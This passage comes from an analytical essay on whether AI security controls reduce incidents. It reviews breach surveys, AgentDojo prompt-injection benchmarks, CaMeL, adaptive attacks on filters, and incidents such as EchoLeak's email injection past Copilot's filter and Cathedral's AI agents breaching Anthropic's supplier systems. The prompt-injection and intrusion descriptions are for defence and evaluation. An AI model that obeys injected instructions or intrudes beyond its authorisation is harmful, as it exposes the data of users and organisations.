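The 97% figure is consistent with all three rows. In the first row, the controls look extremely effective. In the second they make no difference, and in the third the companies that have them do worse than those that don't.

IBM's researchers interviewed only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so they couldn't measure how likely a breach was. IBM nevertheless claims in its press release that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached".

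The 2026 edition comes closer to a comparison. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, and that 40% of all organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the full study, reports that 21% of the 602 organisations, or about 126, had an AI-related incident.

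Around 10 of the 126 organisations that had an AI breach had access controls, and 116 did not. In the whole sample, about 241 organisations had access controls and 361 did not. If both questions measured the same thing, roughly 4% of the organisations with access controls had an AI breach (10 of 241), compared with roughly 32% of those without (116 of 361).

The eightfold difference deserves attention, but there are two good reasons not to treat it as the effect of the controls. First, one question was about "proper" controls and the other was about any access controls. Second, people whose company has just had an AI breach are likely to decide that its controls weren't proper, even if they were no worse than another company's.

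The sample is also a problem because every organisation in it had some kind of breach. Suppose 1,000 large companies have access controls and 1,000 small ones don't, and that 10 companies in each group have an AI breach. The large companies attract more criminals, so 90 of them have a different kind of breach, compared with 10 of the small ones. A survey of breached companies would then find AI breaches at 10% of those with controls and 50% of those without, although the risk of an AI breach was 1% in both groups.

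IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) acknowledges many of these limits in its methodology. It describes the sample as nonstatistical, which rules out margins of error, and probably biased towards organisations with mature security programmes. The researchers also didn't test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from participants.

Year-to-year changes are no better as evidence that controls reduce incidents. AI-related incidents rose from 13% to 21% of the sample, while five of six governance measures became less common. Strict approval of new AI systems, for example, fell from 45% to 38%. Weaker governance may not explain the rise, because each edition uses different organisations and companies also used more AI in the second year. The sixth measure, adversarial testing, rose from 22% to 25%, so inferring cause from these trends would also imply that testing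 causes incidents.

In IBM's 2025 report on breach costs, AI governance policies were associated with breaches that cost about $147,000 less than average. Even if the policies caused the whole saving, this would only show that they reduce the cost of a breach, because the figure doesn't measure how often breaches happen.

The survey is more useful for deciding which risks to address. IBM (2026) found that the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised connections to other software (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Breaches caused by prompt injection cost more, at an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised connections. A company that spent its whole AI security budget on filtering prompts would neglect two of the most common causes.

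### A study of 480 AI incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, compared incidents with three governance frameworks: the AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026. They then used a program to search the reports for words and other signs that the organisation had followed each framework.

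In 77.1% of the incidents, the paper found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires. The GDPR result shows the method's limits most clearly, because 92.2% of the 219 incidents to which the law applied had too little evidence for any verdict.

Public reports are a poor source for judging whether controls reduce incidents. A journalist who writes about a faulty hiring tool will describe the applicants it rejected and probably won't mention whether the company had completed a data protection impact assessment. Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of such assessments in only 0.4% of incidents and list them as "99.6% absent" in a table of governance gaps. The companies may not have done the assessments, or they may have done them without publishing them. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise this distinction elsewhere and argue that missing public documents weaken accountability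 either way. That argument is fair, but it doesn't help to show whether assessments prevent harm.

Many of the organisations also had no legal duty to comply with the AI Act. Emerging Europe reports that the EU has postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

Organisations detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and in 87.5% of these they at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring requirement. For the 456 incidents that outsiders discovered, the figure was 5.3%. Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring a strong indicator of compliance and "plausibly" a contributor to it.

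The scoring partly explains the gap. Their program counted how an incident came to light as one of two signs of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own problem already showed one of them. The database probably also misses most problems that companies find and fix privately. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That leaves a much larger role for automated detection than appears in the public database.

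For security controls, the study has two more limits. Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse, so their results provide little evidence about attacks. The sample also contains only incidents, so there are no organisations without incidents for comparison.

### Tests of single controls

Laboratory tests avoid the problem of comparing different companies, because researchers can run the same system with and without a control. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, tests AI agents on 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking. In its 629 security tests, material that the agent reads contains a hostile instruction. Researchers measure how often the attack succeeds and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

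The table compares filters with designs that restrict what a fooled model can do. The first three rows come from the original benchmark's tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The last two come from a 2025 paper on CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and use a newer model.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (2024) | 69% | About half |
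| Filter that looks for hostile instructions | 41% | 8% |
| Only the tools that the task needs | 73% | About 7% |
| None (2025) | 84% | Not comparable |
| CaMeL | 77% | Blocked by design, within the limits of its rules |

The filter and the restriction on tools stopped about the same share of attacks, but the filter mistook so much harmless text for an attack that the agent's task completion rate fell by 28 percentage points. When the tools were restricted, the rate rose slightly, though this may be chance. This is good support for OWASP's advice to remove tools that a task doesn't need. The restriction can't help when the task requires the tool that the attacker wants to misuse, such as the furniture shop assistant's refund tool.

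CaMeL deals with some of those cases. One model plans the task from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and documents. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action the rules forbid. CaMeL therefore provides a guarantee for the 77% of tasks it completes, rather than an attack success rate that a cleverer attack might raise.

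CaMeL reduces usefulness by seven percentage points and uses nearly three times as many tokens. Someone also has to write its rules, and a rule that allows too much would make its guarantee worthless. CaMeL doesn't stop an attacker from making a summary misleading, because the system can produce a false summary without taking a forbidden action.

Filters and models have probably both improved since 2024, but tests with a fixed set of attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, which included several filters but not CaMeL. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

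These results are not incident rates, because attackers can try more than once. A filter that lets 8% of attacks through has about a 92% chance of failing at least once in 30 independent attempts. A company could buy this filter, find that it performs as tested, and still have nearly as many incidents from determined attackers as before.

### Three incidents and the controls that applied

Well-known incidents are a biased sample, because attacks blocked by a control rarely make the news. They can still show whether a published control addressed the failure and whether the company's certificates gave any warning of it.

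#### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could have sent an email that made Copilot leak internal data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak could count as a near miss under the AI Incident Database's definition, but it would not be a serious incident under the AI Act.

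Microsoft 365 had ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports, and by the time of the disclosure Microsoft also had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covered Copilot. An auditor could have found all the required processes in place without discovering this flaw.

Several published controls applied. Copilot already had a filter against prompt injection, which corresponds to part of the AICM's AIS-15, but Aim's researchers got past it. OWASP's advice on output handling would have been more useful. Preventing Copilot from contacting outside servers in response to the model's output would probably have closed the route the researchers demonstrated. Microsoft had restrictions of this kind too, but they were incomplete, so listing the control on a checklist would have been little evidence that it worked.

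David C's rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading would have protected against other attack routes as well. It would also have made Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks whether a supplier's email agrees with an internal contract needs an assistant that can read both.

#### Salesloft Drift

The software company Salesloft owns Drift, a chat assistant for company websites. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep sales records. Each connection uses a token, a digital key that lets one program into another without a password. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts may have affected more than 700 organisations. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, which all sell security products,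 were among the victims.

Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, found that the attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and later into Drift's cloud systems, where they took the tokens. Input filters and model hardening would have made no difference because the attackers didn't need to fool a language model.

Salesloft advertised ISO/IEC 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports. It had bought Drift only in 2024, and it is unclear how far the certification and reports covered Drift's systems. Cloudflare and other victims also had many certifications, but a company's own audit may not reveal much about a supplier that holds its access credentials.

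The AI standards and older ones both include least privilege and regular replacement of credentials. Either would probably have limited the theft, because a token that could read only the fields Drift needed would have exposed less, and one that expired quickly would have given the attackers less time.

Okta, which sells login software, had set its Salesforce connection to accept tokens only from certain network addresses. The company reported that the attackers tried to use its token and failed. Okta faced the same attackers in the same month as the victims, and its restriction directly explains the different outcome. This is only one company's account, but it is better evidence for a particular control than the 97% figure in IBM's survey.

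#### Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had reached internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The agents got in through flaws in third-party sales, HR and IT software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) says Cathedral did the testing under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for and report flaws. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't fully follow the programme's rules.

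The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on one in the Washington Post, Anthropic said the systems also held some business contacts and basic user account records. The company said the researchers reached no customer conversations, model code or weights.

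The "under 12 hours" in most headlines covers only the successful phase. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

Before the intrusion, Anthropic listed ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and SOC 2 reports on a page about its commercial products. An HR system isn't a commercial product, so the certificates may have covered few of the systems Cathedral reached. Anthropic's listing in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry has no published answers about individual AICM controls.

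The AI Exchange and OWASP's two Top 10 lists are of little use here, because they don't cover ordinary business systems such as a payroll tool. The AICM's older cloud controls on suppliers and access do apply. A company that followed only the newer AI material could easily have missed this risk.

It is hard to judge whether those controls would have prevented the intrusion, since nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. A supplier questionnaire might not have revealed a flaw the supplier didn't know about. Limiting what each outside tool could read would probably have reduced the damage. Alex Stamos, security chief of the software company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) quotes him, in Spanish translation, as calling such connections a "huge problem for everyone".

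Some of Anthropic's controls seem to have worked. Its monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the suppliers had confirmed a fix. It is less clear whether isolation kept the model weights safe, because Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. A criminal who got equally far might have tried to go further.

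### What experts consider most important

Without measurements of whether controls reduce incidents, companies and governments have to rely partly on expert opinion. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research to rank areas where progress would improve AI security. The experts ranked importance and cost-effectiveness separately.

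The experts ranked a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, then sharing information about incidents, then permission frameworks for AI agents. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. For cost-effectiveness, they ranked a public library of security resources first, specifications for rigorous attack tests second and plans for responding to incidents third.

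The experts' high ranking of agent permissions agrees with the results on AgentDojo, but they may well have known those results, so the ranking isn't independent confirmation. The ranking also reflects what they think the field should work on next, and they may rank an established control low because they consider the problem solved. Much of the list concerns foreign governments stealing advanced models, which is a remote risk for a furniture shop with a customer-service assistant.

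Gekker and colleagues disclose that some of them have a financial interest in the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells attack tests and audits, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. RAND told its peer reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the method favoured those companies. That is a better safeguard than most security surveys have, but the result is still the opinion of a small group.

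### How researchers could measure an effect

IBM and the Ponemon Institute could improve their survey cheaply by adding companies that had no breach. They would match each company that had an AI breach with two or three of these by size, industry and use of AI. They would ask all of them which controls they had on a fixed date before the breach, and check the answers against records where possible. This would provide the comparison the survey lacks and reduce the temptation to judge a control by what happened afterwards. Careful companies might still differ from careless ones in ways that matching doesn't capture.

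A randomised trial would deal with that problem. A cyber insurer or a cloud provider could run one, because it already has thousands of customers and some information about their incidents. The trial could work like this:

1. The organisers recruit companies whose AI agents read material from outsiders and can also take actions. They group the companies by size and by how much the agents can do.
2. Within each group, they randomly choose half to get free help with a short set of controls now. The rest get the same help a year later, which makes it fairer to ask them to wait.
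3. The controls are specific enough to test: accounts limited to the data that the task needs, authorisation outside the model, approval for payments and deletions, and tokens that expire.
4. Every company gets the same monitoring from the first day, so that those with the controls don't simply notice more incidents.
5. Reviewers who don't know which group a company is in decide what counts as an incident, using a definition that the organisers publish in advance.

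The definition of an incident would have to settle questions that Sidhu and colleagues list as open, such as whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. A sensible rule would count each cause once per company and record near misses separately. The main result should compare the groups as the organisers originally assigned them, including companies that never finished installing the controls. Otherwise the more careful companies would again select themselves into the group with controls, and the result would partly reflect their carefulness.

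If the controls cut the share of companies that have an incident in a year from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they cut it from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 in each group. Too few companies hold the new AI certificates for a trial of this size, so the trial should test controls that any customer can install.

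The organisers could get an earlier answer by sending harmless simulated attacks to both groups every month and recording whether an agent takes a forbidden action. If the controls reduced successful simulated attacks but not real incidents, the simulations would be a poor model of what attackers do, or most incidents would be coming through routes like the stolen Drift tokens.

A third group could receive a copy of a framework but no help following it. Security bodies mostly distribute their work this way, and the comparison would show whether the document alone changes anything. The organisers would have to recruit 50% more companies, and some in the waiting group would read the free guides anyway, which would make the document's effect look smaller than it is.
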